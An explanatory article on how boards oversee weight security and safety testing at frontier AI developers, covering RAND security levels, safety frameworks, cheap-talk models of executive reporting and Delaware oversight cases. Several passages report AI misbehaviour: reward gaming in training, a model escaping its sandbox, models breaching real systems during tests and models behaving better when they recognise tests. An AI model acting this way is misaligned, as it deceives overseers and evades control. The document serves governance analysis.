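# Board oversight of security and safety testing at frontier AI developers

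## What does a board have to oversee at a frontier AI developer?

A board of directors is the group with final authority over a company. It appoints the chief executive, who runs the company day to day, and can dismiss that person. At a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, the board also oversees two technical subjects that few directors have dealt with elsewhere. The first is security, especially preventing theft of the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The second is safety testing, which checks what a model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards work, both before and after release.

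Some directors are also company executives, often including the chief executive. Outside directors are not employees, so they can disagree with the chief executive without risking a salary or career, which is the main reason for having them. But they are removed from the company's daily work, since they meet only a handful of times a year and rely mostly on papers that executives prepare. Boards usually delegate detailed subjects to committees, which are smaller groups of directors with a written remit. A familiar example is the audit committee, which oversees the accounts. The full board sets each committee's powers, so some committees can make decisions and others only recommend.

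Directors can also approve budgets and policies, demand documents, question staff and hire outside advisers. A specific power to hold back a product is less common. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI gave one to its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which, along with the full board, can delay a model's release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. The company's leadership briefs the committee on the test results, so the committee's use of this power depends heavily on what it hears from the executives who propose the launch.

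### Model weights and how well developers guard them

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, explains that a model's weights deserve more protection than a developer's other secrets because they are the product of its expensive data, research and computing power. These reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids those expenses, but still has to cover the cost of running the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but might be able to work it out from the weights.

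Someone who steals a model's weights also avoids many of its safeguards. Developers stop much misuse with classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and these are not part of the weights. According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5, the version for general use, has broader blocking classifiers. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore also have the restricted model, Mythos 5. Refusals trained into the model itself offer little more protection. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes methods for removing them from any model whose weights a user holds.

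A developer cannot undo the theft of its model weights. It may not even notice the theft, because copying leaves the original in place, and RAND observes that most of the advanced groups that break into networks stay there for years before anyone discovers them. Shivam notes in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that developers who publish weights can neither recall the files nor monitor what people do with them. The same is true of stolen weights. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Its notes point to a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

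To make security comparable between companies, RAND defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attacker that a system can probably withstand.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make an opportunistic or moderate effort |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
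| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Each level has a list of measures. At SL3, for example, staff can work with the weights only through software that makes copying hard, and an elite outside team with access to the system's design and code attacks it. RAND offered the levels as guidance rather than certification, and warned that experts disagree over which real systems meet them. A RAND (2024) press release added that some of the measures against the strongest states were not yet feasible.

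In December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security assessments that place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter and notes that Reuters could not confirm it. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the Financial Times that neither is fully at SL3. It also reports that Anthropic conceded in its August 2026 risk report that its security would not stop sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced techniques, and maintained that no leading developer had reached the level required. In the replies carried by ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), Anthropic called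 for more investment and OpenAI pointed to its multiple layers of protection, but neither rated its own security.

A company's own security labels can mislead a director. Anthropic's safety framework, the written policy that links test results to required safeguards, long used its own scale, the AI Safety Levels (ASL). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced in May 2025 that the company had activated the third level for Claude Opus 4, including stronger protection of the model's weights. That same month, the company amended a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). RAND's SL3 does include insiders among the attackers a developer must withstand. A director who hears that the company meets level three has to ask which scale is meant, who made the assessment,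 and which attackers it excludes.

Google DeepMind ties its security targets more directly to RAND's scale. According to AI Lab Watch, a critical tracker of developers' safety plans, DeepMind's framework recommends levels from SL2 to SL4 depending on what a model can do, but lacks the details that would make the plans credible. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) suggests security roughly in line with SL4 once models could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research. This is a recommendation to the whole industry, which Anthropic cannot promise to follow alone.

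Moving to higher security levels would slow research at companies that compete on speed, because it would mean adopting the measures Rosen lists as missing: isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving staff less access. A security team can estimate how much each measure would slow research and what it would prevent, but directors should be involved in deciding how much speed to give up, because that is a choice about the company's direction. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach beyond model weights to research know-how, some of which staff could pass on in a brief conversation.

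### Safety frameworks and who decides under them

Most frontier developers now have a safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Its core is a commitment to have certain safeguards in place if tests show that a model has passed some threshold of dangerous capability, such as giving real help with making a biological weapon. These safeguards usually include protection of the model's weights. If the required safeguards are not in place, development or release should wait. For a board, the framework is the most useful document the company has, because it states in advance what should happen and directors can hold management to it.

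How useful a safety framework is depends on its drafting. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores measure written commitments, not practice, and a young industry was bound to do badly against criteria from older ones. Two findings matter more to directors than the totals. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for large decisions and do not make clear who has the final decision or a veto. Seven of the twelve scored zero on the involvement of internal audit, the unit that checks a company's controls and reports to the board. Several companies have since published fuller versions, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer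 2026* (2026) found that they sometimes lack clear decision authority.

Anthropic's policy is unusually explicit about the board's role. Specialists at the company draft a Risk Report, which sets out what the models can do, which safeguards exist and how much risk remains, and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the models. They send the decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in choosing Anthropic's directors, only after they have decided. The board and the Trust must approve a report beforehand only when the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that the company's models add little to the danger from its competitors' models. The board also approves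 changes to the policy.

According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to both the company's leadership and the SSC. Google DeepMind relies on internal councils.

### From training to release

Anthropic has published enough about its Mythos models for readers to trace most of their lifecycle, though almost all the available information comes from the company itself.

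The first decision is whether to train at all, and the best-documented example concerns a later model. At the end of November 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that pre-training, the phase in which a model learns from a very large amount of data, would begin in January instead of November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the delay was meant to improve protection of the weights and alignment, meaning how closely the model's behaviour matches human values. Amodei wrote that the company would extend the delay if it was "not satisfied" with its progress, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. A director would want to see written criteria for satisfactory progress before January.

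Training also requires unplanned decisions. Pre-training is followed by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks in simulated environments and earns rewards for success. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company discarded three days of this training for Mythos Preview because the model had learned to game its rewards. The model addressed notes to a reviewer nobody had mentioned and added excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. In April the company froze changes to its environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments as faulty. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes approved environments that its automated monitors had correctly flagged. The account does not name who made these decisions. They look like engineering decisions that directors should not make,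 but a board could judge whether the process is coping from a few figures: how many environments the monitors flag, how often people overrule those flags, and how long the queue is.

Staff use a new model well before the public can. In its April 2026 risk report, Anthropic described heavy internal use of Mythos Preview for coding and generating data, and warned that a model with wide access could tamper with the company's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. At this stage the company decides how much access to give the model and how to monitor it, and the Responsible Scaling Officer approves the deployments that the policy covers. In August, according to the blog commentary on that month's risk report, monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. By the end of the month Anthropic had extended it to most internal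 use of AI agents. It has since treated internal use more like a release. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* describes a delay to one model's full internal deployment and a trial 14-day wait before new models help to build their successors. To oversee internal use, a director would need to know what the model can access and what share of its activity is monitored.

Testing can itself be hazardous, because measuring a dangerous ability often means switching off safeguards. The Next Web reports that an early version of Mythos broke out of its sandbox, a sealed computing environment, and emailed the supervising researcher to report its success. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for a test, got into real computer systems because an outside evaluator's environment had an open internet connection.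 The company admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. Technical staff and outside partners decide where such tests run and when they stop. A board would learn little about these hazards from test scores alone. It would also need the incident reports and, preferably, some results that did not come from management. The US government is one possible source of such results. *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (SecureWorld, 2026) reports that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026.

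Finally, a board has to oversee the judgement that the safeguards are sufficient. In April Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to roughly 50 vetted organisations, and in June, with stronger classifiers ready, it released Fable 5 to everyone. But safeguards protect only where they are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an Anthropic risk report that corrected the previous one, because filters had been off for eleven months on platforms used by contractors. A few contractors also obtained a key that gave them access to Mythos Preview without blocking biological filters for about two weeks, though nobody took the weights. A director who had read only the earlier report would have thought these filters covered parts of the company's operations where they were off, so directors should ask for proof that each safeguard is working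 everywhere the assessment assumes it is.

A committee that reviews only launches gets involved at the last step of this sequence, and some models never reach that step. Anthropic told Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), that it trains many exploratory models it does not intend to release, including one stronger than those it sells. At OpenAI, an unreleased model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI also paused two weeks of reinforcement learning and kept its largest planned run on hold after concluding that Astra, then still in development, might have reached the critical threshold for cyber capabilities. None of these cases would have required a launch review. On paper, the SSC's remit extends beyond launches, since OpenAI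 also promised the committee regular reports on current and future models in its 2024 description.

Anthropic's policy also covers models before release, but the reporting is slow. Risk Reports appear every three to six months and cover internal models that significantly raise the risk. Between reports, the company has 30 days to publish an analysis after deciding that it has such a model in use. The rolled-back training lasted three days and the contractors' access to Mythos about two weeks, so directors who relied on the scheduled reports would read about events of that length after they were over. The policy commits Anthropic to notify the board promptly in one case, when the company substantiates an employee's report that it has broken the policy and finds a material safety risk, which would exclude a sandbox escape that broke no rule.

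## Why do directors know less than the executives who run the tests?

Directors would know less than the executives who send them risk reports even if those reports reached the board on the day staff finished them. Directors have little time, and many lack the training to judge technical evidence. They read what executives choose to show them, and the executives may not know the whole truth themselves. This difference between what technical executives and directors know about the company's risks is an information gap, which economists call information asymmetry. A board needs to know which cause it is dealing with because each needs a different remedy. Longer meetings will not help if executives have left a bad result out of the papers, and even candid executives cannot report the results of a test nobody ran.

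### Time and expertise

Outside directors usually have other work, and some sit on several boards. Fich and Shivdasani (2006), in *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?*, called a board busy if most of its outside directors held three or more directorships. Companies with busy boards were less profitable, and their chief executives' jobs depended less on results. Busy boards of independent directors did no better on this second measure than boards dominated by insiders. Weak companies may attract different directors, so the correlation alone is weak evidence that busy boards cause these problems. But share prices rose relative to the market when busy directors left, and fell when a director became busy by joining another company's board, so investors seem to have thought that directors' attention mattered.

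Adding directors may not help much, because each can leave the reading to the others. In a draft of *A Theory of Board Control and Size*, Harris and Raviv (2005) describe outside directors who each decide how much effort to put into understanding the company and then share what they learn. A director's effort changes the outcome only if none of the others has learned the same thing. Suppose each of the others has a 30% chance of mastering a test report. The chance that a director's effort is needed is then 70% with one colleague but 8% with seven, so directors on the larger board are much more tempted to skim.

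A director's expertise determines how much they learn from an hour of reading. The best evidence that this matters comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and new American stock exchange requirements, which forced many companies to appoint more outside directors. *When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) used this change to separate the effect of outside directors from companies' usual reasons for choosing them. Performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the company and worsened where learning was hard.

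In an earlier draft of the study, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2007) classed a company as hard to understand if few stock analysts followed it, or if the analysts' earnings forecasts were inaccurate or far apart. They looked at 2,897 companies between 1996 and 2005. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of outside directors was associated with a return on assets 2.2 percentage points lower at the hard-to-understand companies and 1.6 points higher at the others. Across all the companies, the two effects roughly cancelled out, which may be why earlier researchers had found so little effect.

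A frontier developer probably belongs with the hard-to-understand companies, since much of the evidence about its risks is technical, confidential and soon out of date. This is a fairly big inference, because the study measured profits and market value rather than safety, and analysts' disagreement about earnings is a weak proxy for how hard a cyber test is to interpret. Still, the mechanism seems likely to carry over, since independence makes it easier for directors to object but doesn't help them recognise when they should.

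### What an interested adviser will reveal

Management generally decides what type of information directors see and how it is structured and framed, as Cutter's *Bridging the Board–Management Gap with AI* (2025), an article by four corporate governance specialists, notes. The article also mentions a study that found a mismatch between what directors consider important to a company's performance and the figures they receive.

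*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gave what became the standard answer to how much a board can learn from someone who wants a particular decision. In its theory, an informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. All messages are equally easy to send, and the receiver cannot check them. The sender ends up revealing only the range in which the truth lies. Messages can be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

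A simple example shows how severe the limit is. Suppose executives learn from testing how large an AI model's safety margin is, measured as a number *s* from 0 (no margin) to 1 (a very wide one). Beforehand, the board considers every value equally likely. The board then chooses how freely to release the model, a number *a* on the same scale. It wants *a* to equal *s*, and its loss is (*a* − *s*)². The executives want a slightly freer release whatever the margin, so their loss is (*a* − *s* − *b*)², where *b* is their bias. Pressure from competitors or confidence in their own engineers could produce this bias without any dishonesty.

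If directors believed exact figures, the executives would add *b* to each one. Directors would come to expect this and subtract *b*, the executives would add more, and the figures would soon mean nothing. Broad categories are more reliable because an executive who wants to exaggerate has to report the next category, and the board may then release the model even more freely than the executive wants.

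The categories must be wide enough to make exaggeration unattractive, and this requirement fixes their sizes. The board's best response to a message is the midpoint of the range it stands for. At the boundary between two ranges, the executives must find both responses equally good, so the boundary value plus *b* has to lie halfway between the two midpoints. It follows that each range is longer than the one below it by 4*b*. If there are *N* ranges and the lowest has length *d*, their lengths add up to *Nd* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*. That total must equal 1, and *d* must be greater than zero, so *N* distinct messages are possible only if

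2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides from Columbia University, derives an equivalent condition step by step.

With a bias of 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the executives can send at most three. These cover margins from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47 and from 0.47 to 1. Bad news is fairly precise because executives who want a freer release have no reason to invent it. The most favourable message covers more than half the scale, so a board that hears it cannot tell an adequate margin from an excellent one. With a bias of 0.25, the left side reaches 1 for two messages, so only one is possible, and the board learns nothing from it because it is the same whatever the tests found. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) confirms that in this case no communication is possible when the bias is 0.25 or more.

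Three messages is also only the maximum. As Dean points out, there is always another stable outcome in which the sender talks at random and the receiver ignores it. If a board treats every safety report as boilerplate, the reports it gets may well contain no useful information.

Directors can ask questions, but in this theory conversation alone achieves little. Blume and colleagues describe a result by Krishna and Morgan in which a preliminary meeting does let more information through, because the two sides jointly produce a random outcome that determines whether the adviser reveals more afterwards. Few board meetings include such a step. Questions are more useful when directors can check the answers, because an executive who lies then risks being caught. Blume and colleagues also discuss theories in which lying makes the adviser worse off, and in those the adviser may reveal everything.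 The three-message limit therefore applies better to a statement such as "we are comfortable with the remaining risk" than to a test log that somebody else can read.

### Strict boards and the case for letting executives decide

In 2007, the economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira published a theory that gives another reason for executives to withhold information. In their account, which Harris and Raviv summarise, a board both advises the chief executive and evaluates their performance. Information that improves the board's advice also gives it more to criticise, so a chief executive tells a strict board less. To hear more, a board may want to promise not to use what it learns when it evaluates the chief executive. Adams and Ferreira also considered splitting the two jobs between separate boards, as is common in Europe.

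A safety committee's power to delay a launch gives executives who want the launch a reason to withhold information from it, but a committee that promised never to act on bad results would be useless. The board might learn somewhat more if it promised not to penalise anyone for reporting a problem early, while keeping its power to delay the model.

The board can also leave the decision to the people who have the information. Harris and Raviv (2008), in the published version of *A Theory of Board Control and Size*, show that shareholders are sometimes better off when insiders control the board. Under a rule in the 2005 draft, outside directors who have learned nothing on their own should delegate unless the loss from the insiders' bias is greater than the loss from deciding without their information. The table applies that rule to the release decision above. The losses are average squared errors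 from the board's point of view, so lower is better.

| Executives' bias | Messages possible | Loss if the board decides from the report | Loss if the executives decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

The board does better by keeping the decision only when the executives' bias is above about 0.29. At 0.25, the executives tell the board nothing useful, but it should still let them decide, because their bias does less harm than deciding without their knowledge would.

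This argument probably justifies leaving routine engineering decisions to management, but it is much weaker for large releases. Harris and Raviv assume that outside directors care only about profit, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people outside the company. A squared loss also treats too much caution and too little as equally bad, although a company can end an unnecessary delay but cannot recall stolen weights. Finally, the comparison assumes that directors stay ignorant, and a board that could verify the results itself would have less reason to delegate.

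Harris and Raviv note in a footnote that outside directors with no information of their own do best to delegate with a cap on what insiders may choose. A safety framework resembles this cap, because executives can proceed until test results reach a threshold that the company set in advance. But the executives also report whether the results have reached it.

### Warnings that get lost on the way up

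Many warnings can also fail to reach the board even if everyone in the chain passes on most of what they know. Suppose a tester reports a problem to a team leader, who tells the head of safety, who tells the chief executive, who tells the board. If each of these four people passes on 70% of warnings, the board hears of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%, of them.

If the board also had an independent channel that caught half of all problems, both routes would miss a problem with a probability of 0.76 × 0.5, or 38%, so the board would hear of 62%. By comparison, cutting the original chain to two handoffs would raise its 24% to 49%, and improving each of the four handoffs to 90% would raise it to 66%. These percentages are only illustrative, but they suggest that a second channel would be a large improvement and that a company could do about as well by making the first more reliable.

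Some filtering is useful, because a board that received every tester's doubts would soon stop reading them. But directors cannot see what managers leave out, so they cannot tell from their board papers whether a manager dropped a false alarm or a real warning.

The 62% figure assumes that the two channels fail independently. If the independent channel catches every warning that management would have passed on, the total is only 50%. The total can fall further if some problems leave no trace in the test results that both channels use. If 40% of problems leave no trace, and the earlier rates hold for the rest, the board hears of 37% of all problems (0.6 × 0.62). Having more people read the same results could not raise the total above 60%. Exceeding that limit requires running different tests or looking at different records.

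The closest evidence on boards that rely on one executive for information comes from ordinary companies. Faleye (2015), in *The costs of a (nearly) fully independent board*, studied about 2,900 American companies between 1998 and 2011. When the chief executive was the only employee on the board, return on assets was 0.78 percentage points lower, against an average of 9.7%. The difference was 0.88 points at companies that needed little outside advice and whose projects were hard for outsiders to verify, and 0.47 points at the others. Faleye attributes this partly to these boards losing regular, unfiltered access to other senior executives.

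Faleye tested whether poor performance had changed the boards, rather than the other way round, and the result held. However, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach argue in a survey of board research that many such studies reflect both how companies choose directors and what those directors then do. Profit is also an indirect measure of whether warnings get through.

Incentives, as well as accidents, can create blind spots. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) extends Crawford and Sobel's theory to a sender who must pay to become informed. A sender who would withhold a finding has little reason to pay for it. At a frontier developer, an executive who did not want to tell the board about a dangerous capability could decline to fund the test most likely to find it. The executive could then answer all of the board's questions truthfully, and an independent channel would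 have nothing to pass on.

### Why safety test results are hard to check

A test of a dangerous capability shows what the testers got a model to do, which may be less than it can do. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 5% of independent attempts. A test that allows one attempt has a 95% chance of missing the capability. The chance of at least one success is 40% with ten attempts and 92% with fifty. A thief with a copy of the weights could make thousands of attempts. Results also depend on the instructions and software tools that testers give the model, and on whether they train it further for the task or remove its tendency to refuse. All this takes skilled staff and computing power that the company could use for products, so a report that the model could not do a task may mean only that the testers ran out of budget.

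Tests of behaviour have a different weakness, because a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. Suppose it recognises 80% of its tests and misbehaves only when it thinks a situation is real. A misbehaviour rate of 1% across all the tests would then mean a rate of 5% in situations that the model takes to be real. Testers can only estimate the share of tests that a model recognises, so they can't make this correction exactly. They can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test, but a model might recognise one without mentioning it. Mythos Preview acted on a guess about its audience when it wrote notes to a reviewer nobody had mentioned.

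Incident counts depend on which runs a company monitors. If it finds no incidents in 300 monitored runs, the true rate could still be as high as one in a hundred, at the usual 95% confidence. At that rate, a company whose AI agents carry out thousands of runs a day could have dozens of incidents daily. The count also excludes unmonitored runs, which may be of a different kind. In August 2026, for instance, Anthropic's monitoring still missed some use of its sensitive computing clusters, where an incident could matter more than in an ordinary office task.

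A board paper may compress all of this into one line, such as "The new model tested below the cyber threshold, behaved as intended, has its safeguards in place and caused no serious incidents." Every part of that sentence could be defensible even if everything in the right-hand column were also true.

| What directors read | What the sentence can leave out |
|---|---|
| "The new model" | Staff tested an earlier version and then trained the model for several more weeks. |
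| "tested below the cyber threshold" | Testers allowed one attempt per task and left the model's refusals switched on. |
| "behaved as intended" | In a third of the runs, the model wrote that it was probably in a test. |
| "has its safeguards in place" | The filters cover the public product but not the platform that contractors use. |
| "caused no serious incidents" | Monitors covered 60% of runs, and a manager reclassified two incidents as minor. |

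The example is invented, but the row on safeguards resembles the lapse on Anthropic's contractor platforms. In that case the company's staff also seem to have been mistaken, so they would not have revealed the problem by being more candid with the board.

A director with some technical knowledge could ask for the missing facts. Several are single numbers that would fit in the same paper: attempts per task, the share of runs in which the model mentioned a test, and the share of activity under monitoring. Checking the answers is harder. An auditor who doubts a company's cash balance can ask its bank, but no outside institution keeps a record of what an unreleased AI model can do. The most direct check is to repeat the test with more effort, but the board would need access to the model, computing power and people who know how to run the test, all of which management normally controls.

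## What does the law require directors to know?

American company law does not require directors to repeat a safety test, or even to have a source of information other than management. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law sets their directors' duties regardless of where the companies have offices. *Board Oversight of AI*, by Gesser, Juergens and colleagues, cites a section of the state's corporation statute that says a director is "fully protected" when relying in good faith on reports from officers, employees or carefully chosen experts about matters within their competence. A director who accepts the head of safety's summary of a cyber test therefore has a good legal defence, even if the summary left out how many attempts the testers allowed.

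Directors of Delaware companies must set up a system that brings serious risks to their attention, and they must respond to its warnings. This duty of oversight comes from court rulings, and lawyers call a suit for breaching it a Caremark claim, after the first of those rulings.

### Two routes to liability

Caremark International, a health care company, pleaded guilty to fraud over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. The case cost the company about $250 million, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to stop the payments. When Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement in 1996, he wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has an adequate system for informing them. Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this idea in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). *Algorithmic Oversight* (Matera, 2026) describes the whole doctrine as structured around information.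 Directors can be liable if they never set up a reasonable reporting system, or if they have one but consciously fail to monitor it or respond to its warnings.

Both routes to liability require bad faith, which is why most claims fail. Company charters commonly protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross carelessness, so a shareholder has to show that the directors knew they were neglecting their duties. Directors who misread an alarming safety report have been careless at worst, but if they understand from the report that the company is breaking the law and do nothing, they have probably acted in bad faith.

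Procedural rules make such a claim even harder to bring. The claim belongs to the company, so a shareholder must normally ask the board to sue. To skip that step, the shareholder must show that at least half of the directors could not judge the request fairly, usually because they would probably be liable themselves. The complaint must set out specific facts before the shareholder can question any witnesses. Most of these facts come from company records, which shareholders have a right to inspect. In March 2025 Delaware narrowed this right mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers, so shareholders are now less likely to find a warning that stayed in executives' emails.

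Shareholder claims that directors had failed in their oversight rarely got far before *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). In that case, Delaware's Supreme Court let a claim proceed against directors of Blue Bell Creameries after a 2015 listeria outbreak traced to the company killed three people. The complaint alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule requiring managers to report such problems to it. Managers had received worrying inspection results that the directors apparently never saw. The company argued that it had followed food regulations and that managers briefed the board on general operations. The court found this insufficient because food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream. Safety testing and the protection of model weights are probably just as central to a company that sells only AI models.

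Later in 2019, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's trial court for company cases, allowed a claim against directors of Clovis Oncology to proceed. This case resembles a dispute over safety tests more closely. Clovis depended heavily on one experimental cancer drug. Under the rules of its clinical trial, only tumour responses confirmed by a later scan counted, but managers also reported unconfirmed ones, which made the drug look better. According to the complaint, directors saw reports that revealed this and did nothing. Several were experts in the field, which made it easier to infer that they had understood the problem. A board that approved a model's release after reading that testers had departed from the safety framework would be in a similar position, except that Clovis's trial was subject to binding drug regulations.

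Executives have a duty of oversight too. In a 2023 case about McDonald's former head of human resources, the Court of Chancery held that officers must watch for serious problems in their own area and report them upward. A chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for a company's security, could therefore be liable for knowingly hiding a serious breach of the law from the board.

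### Hacks and the line between law and business

Claims against directors over cyber breaches have generally failed. Hackers got into the reservation database of Starwood, a hotel group that Marriott had bought, and exposed the personal information of up to 500 million guests. The Delaware Court of Chancery (2021) dismissed the resulting claim against Marriott's directors. Hogan Lovells' *Firemen’s Ret. Sys. of St. Louis v. Sorenson* explains that the court saw the board's handling of data security as a "flawed effort" rather than a deliberate failure to act.

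SolarWinds' directors had done less, according to the complaint in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022). SolarWinds sells software that has access to its customers' computer systems. Russian hackers hid malicious code in its updates, which reached up to 18,000 customers, and the company's shares lost almost 40% of their value. The full board had not discussed cybersecurity in the 26 months before the company discovered the attack. One committee had heard a single briefing, in February 2019, and a follow-up listed in the briefing's slides never took place. The company had used the password "solarwinds123" for at least two years.

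Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock agreed that cybersecurity was mission critical for such a company, but he dismissed the claim. The board had at least a minimal reporting system, and he counted the single briefing as an instance of oversight. A security specialist had warned technology and marketing executives in 2017, but the complaint did not allege that the directors knew. SolarWinds also had not broken any binding rule (positive law). It had received guidance on cybersecurity disclosure from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of public companies, and a guide from its stock exchange, but neither required particular security measures. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in May 2023, as SC Media reported.

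Delaware judges distinguish breaches of positive law from business risk because directors have no discretion to break the law, but taking risks is much of their job. Holding directors liable whenever a risk turned out badly would mean judging in hindsight decisions that may have been sensible at the time. A binding rule also makes bad faith easier to prove, since a director who reads that the company is violating it can hardly defend letting the violation continue as a business judgment. In a hack, someone else commits the crime, and Glasscock quoted the Marriott ruling's description of that company as "the victim of an illegal act rather than the perpetrator".

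The distinction matters for model weights. Suppose directors decide to stay at RAND's third security level because the fourth would slow research too much, and a foreign intelligence service then steals the weights. Unless some law required the fourth level, a Delaware court would probably treat this as a business decision, however bad the consequences. Glasscock did not rule out liability over business risk in some "extreme hypothetical", but he knew of no Delaware case that had imposed it.

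### Boeing before and after it had a safety committee

Shareholders sued Boeing's directors twice over aircraft safety, and the board changed its oversight in between, so Boeing is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. Two crashes of the 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the first claim go ahead on both routes to liability. The complaint alleged that the board had no working system for overseeing safety, and that it then failed to treat the first crash as a warning about the aircraft and responded to it mainly as a publicity and legal problem.

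The parties settled that November for reforms and $237.5 million, payable to Boeing. Zurn also decided the second case, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. Her opinion (Zurn, 2026) records in unusual detail what a board's safety committee received.

| | Before the crashes | After the reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | None responsible for aircraft safety | An Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors, which met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024 |
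| Full board | No regular discussion of safety | Safety discussed at every meeting |
| Incidents | No rule that managers must report them to the board | Reports of significant incidents meant to reach directors within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable |
| Expertise | No requirement for safety expertise | At least three directors with relevant knowledge |
| Staff concerns | No regular route to the board | Regular updates on a confidential reporting programme |

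On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a Boeing 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Seven passengers and a crew member had minor injuries. The fuselage had arrived from the supplier Spirit AeroSystems with defective rivets, and workers had to remove four bolts and open the plug to replace them. Nobody on the job that day had experience opening and closing door plugs. The workers replaced the rivets but did not put the bolts back, carried out no quality inspection and made no record of the removal. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, later alleged that Boeing had breached its requirements 97 times, and accident investigators described "systemic nonconformance issues" at Boeing.

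The company's dedicated committee of qualified directors did not prevent a serious manufacturing failure, though nobody can tell from one company how many other failures it did prevent. Unlike the earlier board, the committee responded quickly. It met within a day of the accident, and some of its members joined an inspection of the factory less than two weeks later.

In their second complaint, the shareholders spent 95 pages listing reports of manufacturing problems that the directors had received, and argued that nearly all of them were red flags. Zurn dismissed the complaint. Many of the reports concerned business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce and late parts, and others involved problems that the shareholders did not connect to the door plug. She accepted Boeing's argument that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is", and worried that the shareholders would turn thorough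 reporting into evidence of disloyalty.

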